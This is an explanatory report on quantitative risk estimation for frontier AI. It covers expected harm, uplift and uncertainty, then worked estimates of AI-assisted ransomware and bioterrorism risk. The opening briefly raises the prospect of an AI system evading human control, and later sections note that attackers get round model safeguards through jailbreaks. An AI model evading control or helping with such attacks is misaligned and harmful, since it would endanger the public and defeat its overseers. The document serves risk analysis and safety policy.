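# Sensitivity analysis, scenarios and tail-risk measures in risk estimates for frontier AI

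## What a risk estimate for a frontier AI system contains

A risk estimate for a frontier AI system states how likely a given harm from the system is and how large that harm would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts a system as frontier if it can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The paper's own examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, no longer qualify because newer models have surpassed them. The harms in question are large. Criminals might use a model to attack critical infrastructure, terrorists might use one to acquire a biological weapon, and some researchers worry that a system could evade human control and do damage on its own. A company that trains or releases such a model accepts some level of risk, even if nobody has written that level down.

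An estimate can be a word ("unlikely"), a band (1–5%) or a number with a range around it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards accept all of these. An advantage of numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damages. If losses then stay flat, the model's builders have to find the error, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise could be defended after almost any outcome. A drawback is that people tend to trust a precise-looking figure more than its assumptions justify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for numbers but warns about this bias.

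The usual account of what a risk estimate contains comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which draws many of its examples from nuclear power. It reduces risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The risk is defined as the full table of answers, in which each row gives a scenario's description, its probability and a measure of its damage.

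They also added a last row for events nobody had thought of, and insisted on giving it a probability like any other row. They based that probability on the fact that no such event had occurred in all the years of operating experience. Frontier AI has few years of operating experience, so the same kind of evidence is much weaker.

### Expected harm, baseline and uplift

The simplest way to boil the table down to one figure is to multiply each probability by its damage and add up the results. This gives the expected harm: the average harm over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability, usually per year. An engineering textbook, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, gives the unit as euros per year. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, calculate risk as the product of how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much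 harm follows. For deliberate attacks that comes to:

attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success = expected harm per year

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals attempt one type of attack 100 times a year, that each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and that a success costs the victims $10 million on average. The expected harm is then 100 × 0.02 × $10 million = $20 million a year.

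Each term can combine several quantities. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, because a model might both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones. They divide the probability of success into steps, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities. If attackers get into a network 20% of the time, spread through it in half of those cases, and extract a ransom in 20% of the cases where they spread, the probability of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or the 2% used in the example.

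The baseline is the risk that would exist without the AI system, and uplift is the increase that the system causes. Suppose the $20 million is the baseline and a new model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%. Expected harm rises to $30 million, an uplift of $10 million. If the model also increases the number of attempts from 100 to 150, expected harm reaches $45 million. The uplift is now $25 million, more than the sum of the two separate effects ($10 million each), because the number of attempts is multiplied by the chance of success.

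The estimated uplift depends a good deal on the baseline. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of negligible or no AI use. A developer about to release another model might prefer a baseline in which its rivals' models are already on sale, which would usually give a smaller uplift for the same total harm. Loss of control has no ordinary baseline, because without the AI system there is nothing to lose control of.

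The same team estimated baseline values from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, then had specialists review them. They tested one cybersecurity reviewer by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the team tested only one reviewer and had warned him that some values might be false, and his only comment on one of the altered steps was that the figures felt "a little high".

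Kaplan and Garrick objected to calling expected harm "the risk". A catastrophe that costs $20 billion and strikes once in a thousand years on average has the same expected harm as two $10 million losses every year, $20 million a year, but hardly anyone would regard the two as equivalent. They wanted a curve that shows how likely losses above each size are. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise calls expected value insufficient for a decision-maker who gives more weight to extremes than to the average.

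### Two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about a fixed quantity, from aleatory uncertainty, which is variation from one year or event to the next. Paté-Cornell illustrates both with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a known probability of one in six, but the result of the next throw is still uncertain (aleatory). If the die may be loaded, the probabilities are uncertain too (epistemic).

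The invented example contains both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that the 2% is exactly right, that the 100 attempts succeed or fail independently, and that every success costs exactly $10 million. Then about 13% of years pass with no loss, while about 5% bring five or more successes and losses of at least $50 million. Better research would not narrow that spread. But the 2% may also be wrong, and better evidence would help with that. If the true figure is 1%, the average yearly loss is $10 million, and if it is 4%, the average is $40 million. Touzet and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the larger problem with advanced AI, because the record is short and because developers train these systems on data instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour.

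Kaplan and Garrick kept both by drawing a family of risk curves instead of a single one. An analyst could then be, say, 90% confident that losses above a given size occur no more often than a given rate. Many AI estimates contain less information than this. In Murray and colleagues' method, the randomness represents only the experts' uncertainty about average values, not chance variation from year to year. A range of $10 million to $40 million from such a model is a range of plausible averages, so next year's loss could easily fall outside it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where rare, very large losses matter, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

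### Where the numbers come from

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting numerical judgements and ranges from experts, used mostly because data are lacking. The best-known form is the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes its core as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert estimates alone, the group discusses the results, each expert revises, and the organisers combine the revised figures without requiring agreement. For every quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies within the range. To estimate uplift, the organisers tie the question to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They specify the hardest task that a model can reliably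 solve and ask how likely a criminal group with that model is to succeed at a given step. A single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work. The value of the answers depends on the evidence available to the experts. Cyber specialists have decades of incident records, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, while panels on biological weapons must reason about attacks that have never happened. Groups of experts also differ from one another, enough that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats even the human judgements as an uncertain standard of comparison.

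Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for the result. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution. Suppose, in the invented example, that experts are 90% sure that each input lies between half and double its stated value: 50 to 200 attempts, a 1% to 4% chance of success, and $5 million to $20 million per success. Multiplying all the low ends gives $2.5 million and multiplying all the high ends gives $160 million, but independent errors seldom all point the same way. If the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (in which falling below half is as likely as exceeding double), nine in ten simulated results fall between about $6 million and $66 million. This narrower range depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Murray and colleagues capture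 some of the dependence between inputs by taking all the inputs in any one draw from a single expert, so that a pessimist's figures stay together. They acknowledge that their model does not account for the additional attackers who would presumably try if success became more likely.

### Capability thresholds

Developers mostly do not base their decisions on estimates of this kind. Their safety frameworks are policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs additional safety measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found this to be the most common approach in such frameworks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe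 harm".

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This finding is important, but nobody could compute an expected loss from it, because it doesn't include the number of people who would misuse Astra, the state of their targets' defences or the cost of a successful attack.

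Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how capable and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output. In the invented example, when the model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm is $3 million with 10 attempts a year and $300 million with 1,000. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so it crosses the same capability thresholds.

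Some frameworks quantify the harm they aim to prevent. OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave it 0% for expressing tolerable risk as a quantified severity and probability, because it gives no probability for any of the specific risks. Civil aviation offers an example of such a probability. The US regulator's limit for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

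There is still a decent case for capability thresholds. A laboratory can test what a model can do far more easily than it can estimate what people will do with it, and a numerical limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds until risk estimates improve. If a company skips the first step and its threshold ignores likelihood, the threshold may permit too much harm, or it may hold back a model whose dangerous abilities few people could reach or use. The estimates needed to set a risk limit and apply it to thresholds were still immature in April 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* called risk modelling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical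 sectors.

### What to ask of an estimate

Sensitivity analysis measures how far a figure such as $20 million a year shifts when the inputs or the structure of the model change. It would show, for instance, whether the next month of research should go into refining the 2% or the $10 million.

The figure also depends on the circumstances it assumes. A hundred attempts a year may be a fair guess while only vetted customers can use a model, but far too low once anyone can download it. Scenario analysis describes such circumstances and estimates the risk in each, sometimes along with how likely each one is.

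An average gives little information about the worst outcomes. Tail-risk measures, such as value at risk and expected shortfall, describe losses in the worst few per cent of cases. They could distinguish a steady loss of $20 million a year from a small yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe with the same average loss, provided they extend far enough into the tail to include the catastrophe.

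## How cyber risk estimates respond to higher AI capability

Cyber crime is a convenient first case because it is common and much of the damage can be measured in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack and estimates the yearly economic harm from each at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best models of late 2025, and a hypothetical model that reliably solves the tasks in two cyber benchmarks. The estimate rose in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, and the estimates rose further with the hypothetical model. The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. Human specialists estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, and a language model supplied the estimates for the rest.

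### From a type of attack to a yearly loss

The team first combined types of attacker, target and attack method, then kept the combinations that were realistic, common in the historical record and likely to benefit from AI. The nine remaining scenarios range from invoice fraud against a company by a lone amateur to theft of missile designs by a state agency.

The one scenario published in full is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A gang of about ten people, with roughly $1 million in resources, exploits an unpatched flaw in a web application at a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its systems, and demands a ransom to unlock the systems and keep the data private.

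The team split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, which left 11 for the ransomware gang. They left out hiding from security software because success at most of the other steps already depends on it, so counting it again would overstate the attack's difficulty.

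In the baseline, the team treated the two preparatory steps, scanning for targets and obtaining tools, as certain to succeed. They put the chance of breaking in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50%, of gaining administrator rights at 70% and of spreading to other machines at 65%. They gave each of the five remaining steps an 80% to 90% chance. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that every step succeeds.

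The other inputs involved more guesswork. Nobody keeps a census of ransomware gangs, so the team started from an assumed 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from a larger group for a share of the takings. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of the gangs attacked companies of this kind, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of what was left got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. For the number of attempts per gang, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and they settled on 200. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million: $650,000 for recovery and, because they assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, another $165,000 in ransom. The expected harm is then:

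10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

These inputs are less separate than they appear in the formula. The figure of 350 attempts, for example, came from dividing an estimate of about 35 successful attacks per gang by an assumed success rate of 10%. Dividing by the team's final rate of 6.4% instead gives about 550.

They checked the result against recorded payments. If all ransomware criminals earned as much as the members of these ten gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. The two figures agree fairly well for such rough inputs, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the estimated harm, and doesn't test how much AI adds.

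### Why the steps multiply

The 6.4% is a product of conditional probabilities, like the 2% in the earlier invented example. For steps s₁ to sₙ, with a vertical bar standing for "given":

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps works whether or not the steps are independent, provided that experts estimate each step's probability given success at all earlier steps. Suppose that half of all companies are careless and half are careful, and that each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time against a careless company and 10% of the time against a careful one. Each step succeeds half the time overall, so multiplying the two overall rates gives 25%. The correct answer is 41%, because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably inside a careless company, which raises the second step's chance of success to 82%. To keep the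 questions manageable, Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume success only at the previous step. This is equivalent if the experts take success at that step to imply success at all earlier ones.

Because the probabilities multiply, modest help at many steps can have a large combined effect. Five steps with a 0.5 chance each give an overall success rate of 3.1%. If AI raises each chance to 0.7, an increase of 40%, the overall rate is 16.8%, more than five times as high.

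Now suppose that one of the five steps stays at a 5% chance of success. If the other four each have a 50% chance, the attack succeeds 0.3% of the time. If they each have a 70% chance, it succeeds 1.2% of the time, and even at 100% it succeeds only 5% of the time. An AI system that raised the weak step to 50% would multiply the success rate by ten, even if it helped with no other step. So an estimate may hardly move through several generations of models and then jump. The language model reasoned this way in the scenario of sabotage against a large electricity utility, writing that late-2025 AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, whereas AI that had saturated the benchmarks probably could.

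Real attackers can sometimes go round an obstacle, and the models allow for this within a step. For example, if exploiting a flaw works 50% of the time and stealing a password works 40% of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who can try both will gain administrator rights 70% of the time. But each model has only one route through the whole attack, so a 5% cap may partly reflect the modellers' choice of route. The models also count each step as either a success or a failure, so they leave out clumsy break-ins that work but make later detection more likely.

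### How a benchmark score enters the estimate

The estimates use two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of AI capability. The team considered two dozen benchmarks and rejected most, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark answers. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

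Each input in the risk model depends on one of two benchmarks, BountyBench or Cybench. In the ransomware scenario, BountyBench determines the estimates for breaking in, running code, gaining administrator rights, and the number of gangs and attempts. Cybench determines those for spreading through the network, encrypting files, extortion and the cost to the victim. Some of these pairings are weak. For example, the team concede that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiation. They chose Cybench for it because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attackers would encrypt the files.

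For each benchmark, the calculation uses the hardest task that the AI can solve and assumes that it can solve every easier one too. Real systems sometimes fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model o3, found the flaw in five BountyBench tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from 1 upwards for as long as the total stayed within 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they counted Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. For Cybench they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. They took its hardest solvable task to be one that the fastest human team solved in 43 minutes.

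Those two placements make up the late-2025 setting. In the saturated setting, the AI can solve the hardest task the team selected from each benchmark. Both settings assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the model and that defenders do not respond. The team justify the first assumption by noting that people still get round the safeguards on frontier models, and the second by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. If safeguards improve, the formula will need another factor, the probability that an attacker gets access to the dangerous capability.

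### What nine specialists estimated

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for their Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. Each had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of task difficulty, giving ranges and reasons for the 50 estimates. They did this in two rounds, and between the rounds superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions) led an online discussion.

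The specialists' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The variation in quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while the variation in probabilities stayed about the same. The scales may partly explain this, because probabilities can't exceed 100%, which leaves high estimates little room to differ. Quantities have no such limit, so one specialist could expect twice as many gangs and another twenty times as many.

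The specialists also disagreed about how ransomware works as a business. Some thought that technical skill had never been the main barrier for new gangs, because they need an established group to accept them as affiliates. LockBit, the most active such group in 2022, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without an affiliation and reuse old, freely available ransomware code. The counterargument was that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a name they know. The specialists were also divided over whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. In earlier models the two abilities tended to improve together, but some thought that newer training methods, which concentrate on technical tasks, had weakened the link.

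A few answers look like mistakes. One specialist gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as someone aware of being an outlier probably should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across specialists, with a mean of 0.38, so some seem to have been overconfident or underconfident throughout. With only nine participants, one such person can noticeably shift the result.

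### A language model in place of the specialists

Covering all nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate them. They gave it five personas, including a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst, and asked each for a full set of estimates. One human specialist then checked the estimates for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the quantities are multiplied together to estimate total risk. For example, if the simulated experts' figures for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the harm per success were each half the human figures, their expected harm would be one-eighth as large. The increases in total risk that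 the human experts estimated were much larger than the simulated ones, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten.

The team therefore suspect that the simulated totals are too low. The personas may have contributed to this, since the description of the network-defence specialist specified "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities". The human total isn't necessarily right either. The human estimates produced a lopsided distribution, in which a minority of very high outcomes pulled the mean above at least three-quarters of the results.

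The simulated estimates also did not rise steadily with capability. The team had told Claude that the hypothetical attacker's AI could solve a given task and every easier one, so a harder task should never have produced a lower estimate, but sometimes it did. The estimates may have depended on how relevant the task looked to the attack step, or the team may have misjudged which tasks were harder. The human estimates did rise steadily, but the specialists saw all the tasks together and may have felt obliged to give harder ones higher numbers.

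### The results at the two capability settings

All the results for the nine scenarios come from the simulated experts. The levels in brackets are from a scale by the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected harm with late-2025 AI, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
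| Phishing and invoice fraud | Lone amateur (OC1) | Higher, by the largest multiple of the nine |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | One to three criminals (OC2) | Higher, with more attacks but no better chance of success |
| Phishing for passwords to sell on | One to three criminals (OC2) | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Higher |
| Ransomware against small and medium companies | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Higher |
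| Ransomware against large companies | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Lower |
| Sabotage of a mid-sized electricity utility | Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large electricity utility | Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Higher |
| Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Top state unit (OC5) | Lower |

Phishing ranked highest because, according to the simulated experts, existing models already help criminals research individuals and write personalised emails. The team found no clear relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI helps them, and no single input drove the increase in every scenario.

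They also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger victims. They found little sign of this for ransomware, since the number of gangs attacking small companies grew while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The evidence for electricity utilities was mixed, because the number of attackers grew faster for large utilities but the number of successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

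The ransomware scenario against small companies has the most detailed figures. These are the most likely values for each input, with the simulated experts' answers in the two right-hand columns:

| Input | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
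| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

None of these changes is large, but the chance of a successful attack, which is the product of the values for all the steps, rises from 6.4% to about 11% and then 14%. Expected harm rises from $102 million a year to roughly $260 million and then $590 million.

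That is a crude calculation, and the team warn that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound. Their full simulation draws from each expert's whole range instead. With late-2025 AI, it gives a most likely total of $103 million a year, with nine in ten results between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With saturated benchmarks, the most likely total is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. (The $103 million looks almost identical to the baseline of $102 million, but the two are not comparable. The baseline is a simple product, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average.)

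The most likely total nearly doubles between the two AI settings, but the uncertainty at either setting spans a factor of about a hundred or more. Knowing exactly how capable the next model will be would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty about the harm.

### Why the estimate fell in two scenarios

A fall in expected harm when attackers get AI is surprising, and Murray and colleagues offer two explanations that they think worked together. One is that, in the simulated experts' reasoning, late-2025 tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Each reduction was small, but the reductions multiply, so if four inputs each fall by 10%, the total falls by about a third. In the espionage scenario all four main inputs fell, although the simulated experts acknowledged that a top state unit could probably limit such problems.

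The other explanation is a flaw in the method. Claude often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, even though the team had shown it the baseline's ranges. In an invented example, the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.2 million to $9 million. The team used a bounded distribution for quantities, whose mean is the low end plus four times the most likely value plus the high end, all divided by six. The baseline mean is therefore $2.2 million. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely damage to $1.1 million but gives a range of $0.6 million to $1.6 million, the mean falls to $1.1 million. Expected harm per attack halves even though the expert thinks the typical attack has become more damaging.

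The second explanation seems more worrying because the same narrowing also occurred in scenarios where the total rose. The team noticed that it lowered individual inputs in the two password and data-theft scenarios and in the traffic-flooding scenario, but increases elsewhere outweighed these drops. The rise in those totals may therefore be understated.

The team call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think relative comparisons, such as which threats to deal with first, may still be useful. This is reasonable, but the narrowing would have affected the comparisons too. Some baselines were more lopsided than others, so it would have lowered the estimates for some scenarios more than for others.

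Better validation would help, but Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that there are few data on harm that anyone can directly link to AI. Cyber losses also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to AI. A survey by the security company Sophos found that the average ransom payment halved in a single year, from $2 million to $1 million. Expected harm in one scenario roughly doubles between the two AI settings, and swings of that size could easily hide such a change.

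### When the benchmark runs out

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half in 2025. By mid-2026, reported scores had reached about 93%. The team ranks 42 Cybench tasks by difficulty and uses the 38th to define the saturated setting. Under the team's simplest conversion rule, a model that solves 93% of the 42 tasks, or 39, reaches that setting. It would fall slightly short if its score left out some tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. Either way, models had roughly reached a level of ability on this benchmark that was hypothetical in December 2025.

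The estimate for saturated AI does not necessarily apply yet. In the ransomware scenario, moving only the Cybench inputs to their saturated values raises expected harm by about 7%, using the simulated experts' most likely values. Nearly all of the remaining increase depends on BountyBench, which is used to estimate success at breaking in and gaining administrator rights, as well as the number of attacks. The human specialists' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench. This might be because BountyBench tasks resemble real attacks more closely, or because the five that the specialists saw covered a wider range of difficulty.

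Saturation also limits how well the method can reflect further gains in capability. Murray and colleagues chose only benchmarks that current models had not yet saturated, so that the estimates could extend to future systems. Cybench barely meets that condition now. Once a model can solve the hardest task in the benchmark, a far more capable successor gets the same score and therefore the same risk estimate. The saturated setting marks the end of the benchmark's scale, so it does not represent a worst case.

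A harder test, such as a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, would extend the scale, but specialists would have to make new estimates for it. They would have better evidence than in 2025, because they could now try out a model that solves nearly all of Cybench instead of imagining what an attacker could do with one.

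## How biological risk estimates respond to assumed AI help

Estimates of biological risk rest on even less evidence than estimates of cyber crime, because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Some researchers therefore ask experts how their forecasts would change if AI reached a stated level of ability. Others build a risk model from inputs such as the number of trained biologists. Both approaches suggest that the assumed AI abilities could multiply the risk by roughly four to seven. The largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices found no clear effect, although it was too small to rule out a substantial one.

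### Forecasts that depend on a condition

In a conditional forecast, an expert estimates how likely an event would be if something else were true. A researcher might ask for the probability of a human-caused epidemic, then for the same probability if AI can match expert virologists, and then again with safeguards in place. Because the same expert answers all three questions, the differences between the answers show how much that expert thinks each assumption changes the risk, even if the estimates are all too high or too low.

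Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put questions like these to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert gave these probabilities:

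| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers keep the weights of their frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Going by the medians, these measures would cancel about nine-tenths of the increase.

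Assuming a high AI test score raised the experts' median estimate slightly more than assuming that half of all non-experts could make a virus with AI help, even though the second assumption is much closer to the harm itself. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign of wider abilities that would also help trained biologists.

A conditional forecast includes everything that the expert expects to accompany the condition, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is not a pure measure of uplift. Nor is 0.3% a baseline without AI, because it already allows for the chance that the ability will arrive. A consistent forecaster's answers satisfy:

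P(epidemic) = P(ability) × P(epidemic | ability) + P(no ability) × P(epidemic | no ability)

Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching them in time, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most of the panel expected this to happen only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists in April 2025.

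A forecaster who stuck to those answers would then have moved to 1.5%. Some months later, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median was again 0.3%, even though they used a broader definition of the event that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The panels differed, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests caution about treating a conditional forecast as a prediction of what experts will believe once the condition comes true.

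The medians also don't show how much the respondents disagreed. Of the 77 respondents (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists), a quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The virology condition raised the median in the earlier study by a factor of five, so the choice of forecaster can evidently change the estimate far more than the assumption about AI does.

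### From ten percentage points to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk from its parts. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation, and co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study, which he also used as evidence, so the two estimates are not independent. He considers only "lone wolf" attacks, by one to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people. His model is a product of six inputs, like the attack models earlier in this report, with separate values for three groups of people:

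| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| Share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Low |
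| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share whom someone would catch or stop, but his totals fit much better if the figures are success rates.)

For the PhDs, 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 capable people. Multiplying by 0.3 per million gives a 0.6% yearly chance of an attack, and a fifth of that, 0.12%, is the chance of an epidemic. The graduates add 0.03 percentage points and everyone else adds 0.01. The total of 0.16% is close to the 0.15% that Righetti gets from a Monte Carlo simulation. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk even though they make up less than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

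Righetti then supposes that a trial finds that AI raises the share of graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%. He also supposes that AI can help them write a satisfactory attack plan. In his simulation the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to 1.05%. The 10 points alone would not do this, because he changes several other inputs as well. Making his changes one at a time, with the central values above, gives:

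| Change, added to those before it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles to 40% | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

The 10-point rise triples the risk. The rest of the increase depends on Righetti's judgement that a tool this useful to graduates would also help other people and tempt more of them to try. Doubling willingness adds 0.45 percentage points at the end of this sequence but would add only 0.04 at the baseline, when few graduates could succeed. The third input stays the same because Righetti assumes that the lower natural ability of the additional people who get that far roughly cancels out the help with planning.

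He estimates 2,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 14,000 with AI help. These figures are medians of skewed distributions, which is why multiplying the central values gives about twice as many deaths. The 90% intervals for the simulated results run from 146 to 35,000 deaths in the baseline and from 1,200 to 305,000 with AI help. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians. Expected harm is a mean, so 14,000 may considerably understate it even if every input is right.

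In a more severe scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous pathogen. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but the deaths rise to 52,000 because Righetti assumes each epidemic kills four times as many people. A threshold based only on the probability of an attack would miss most of that change.

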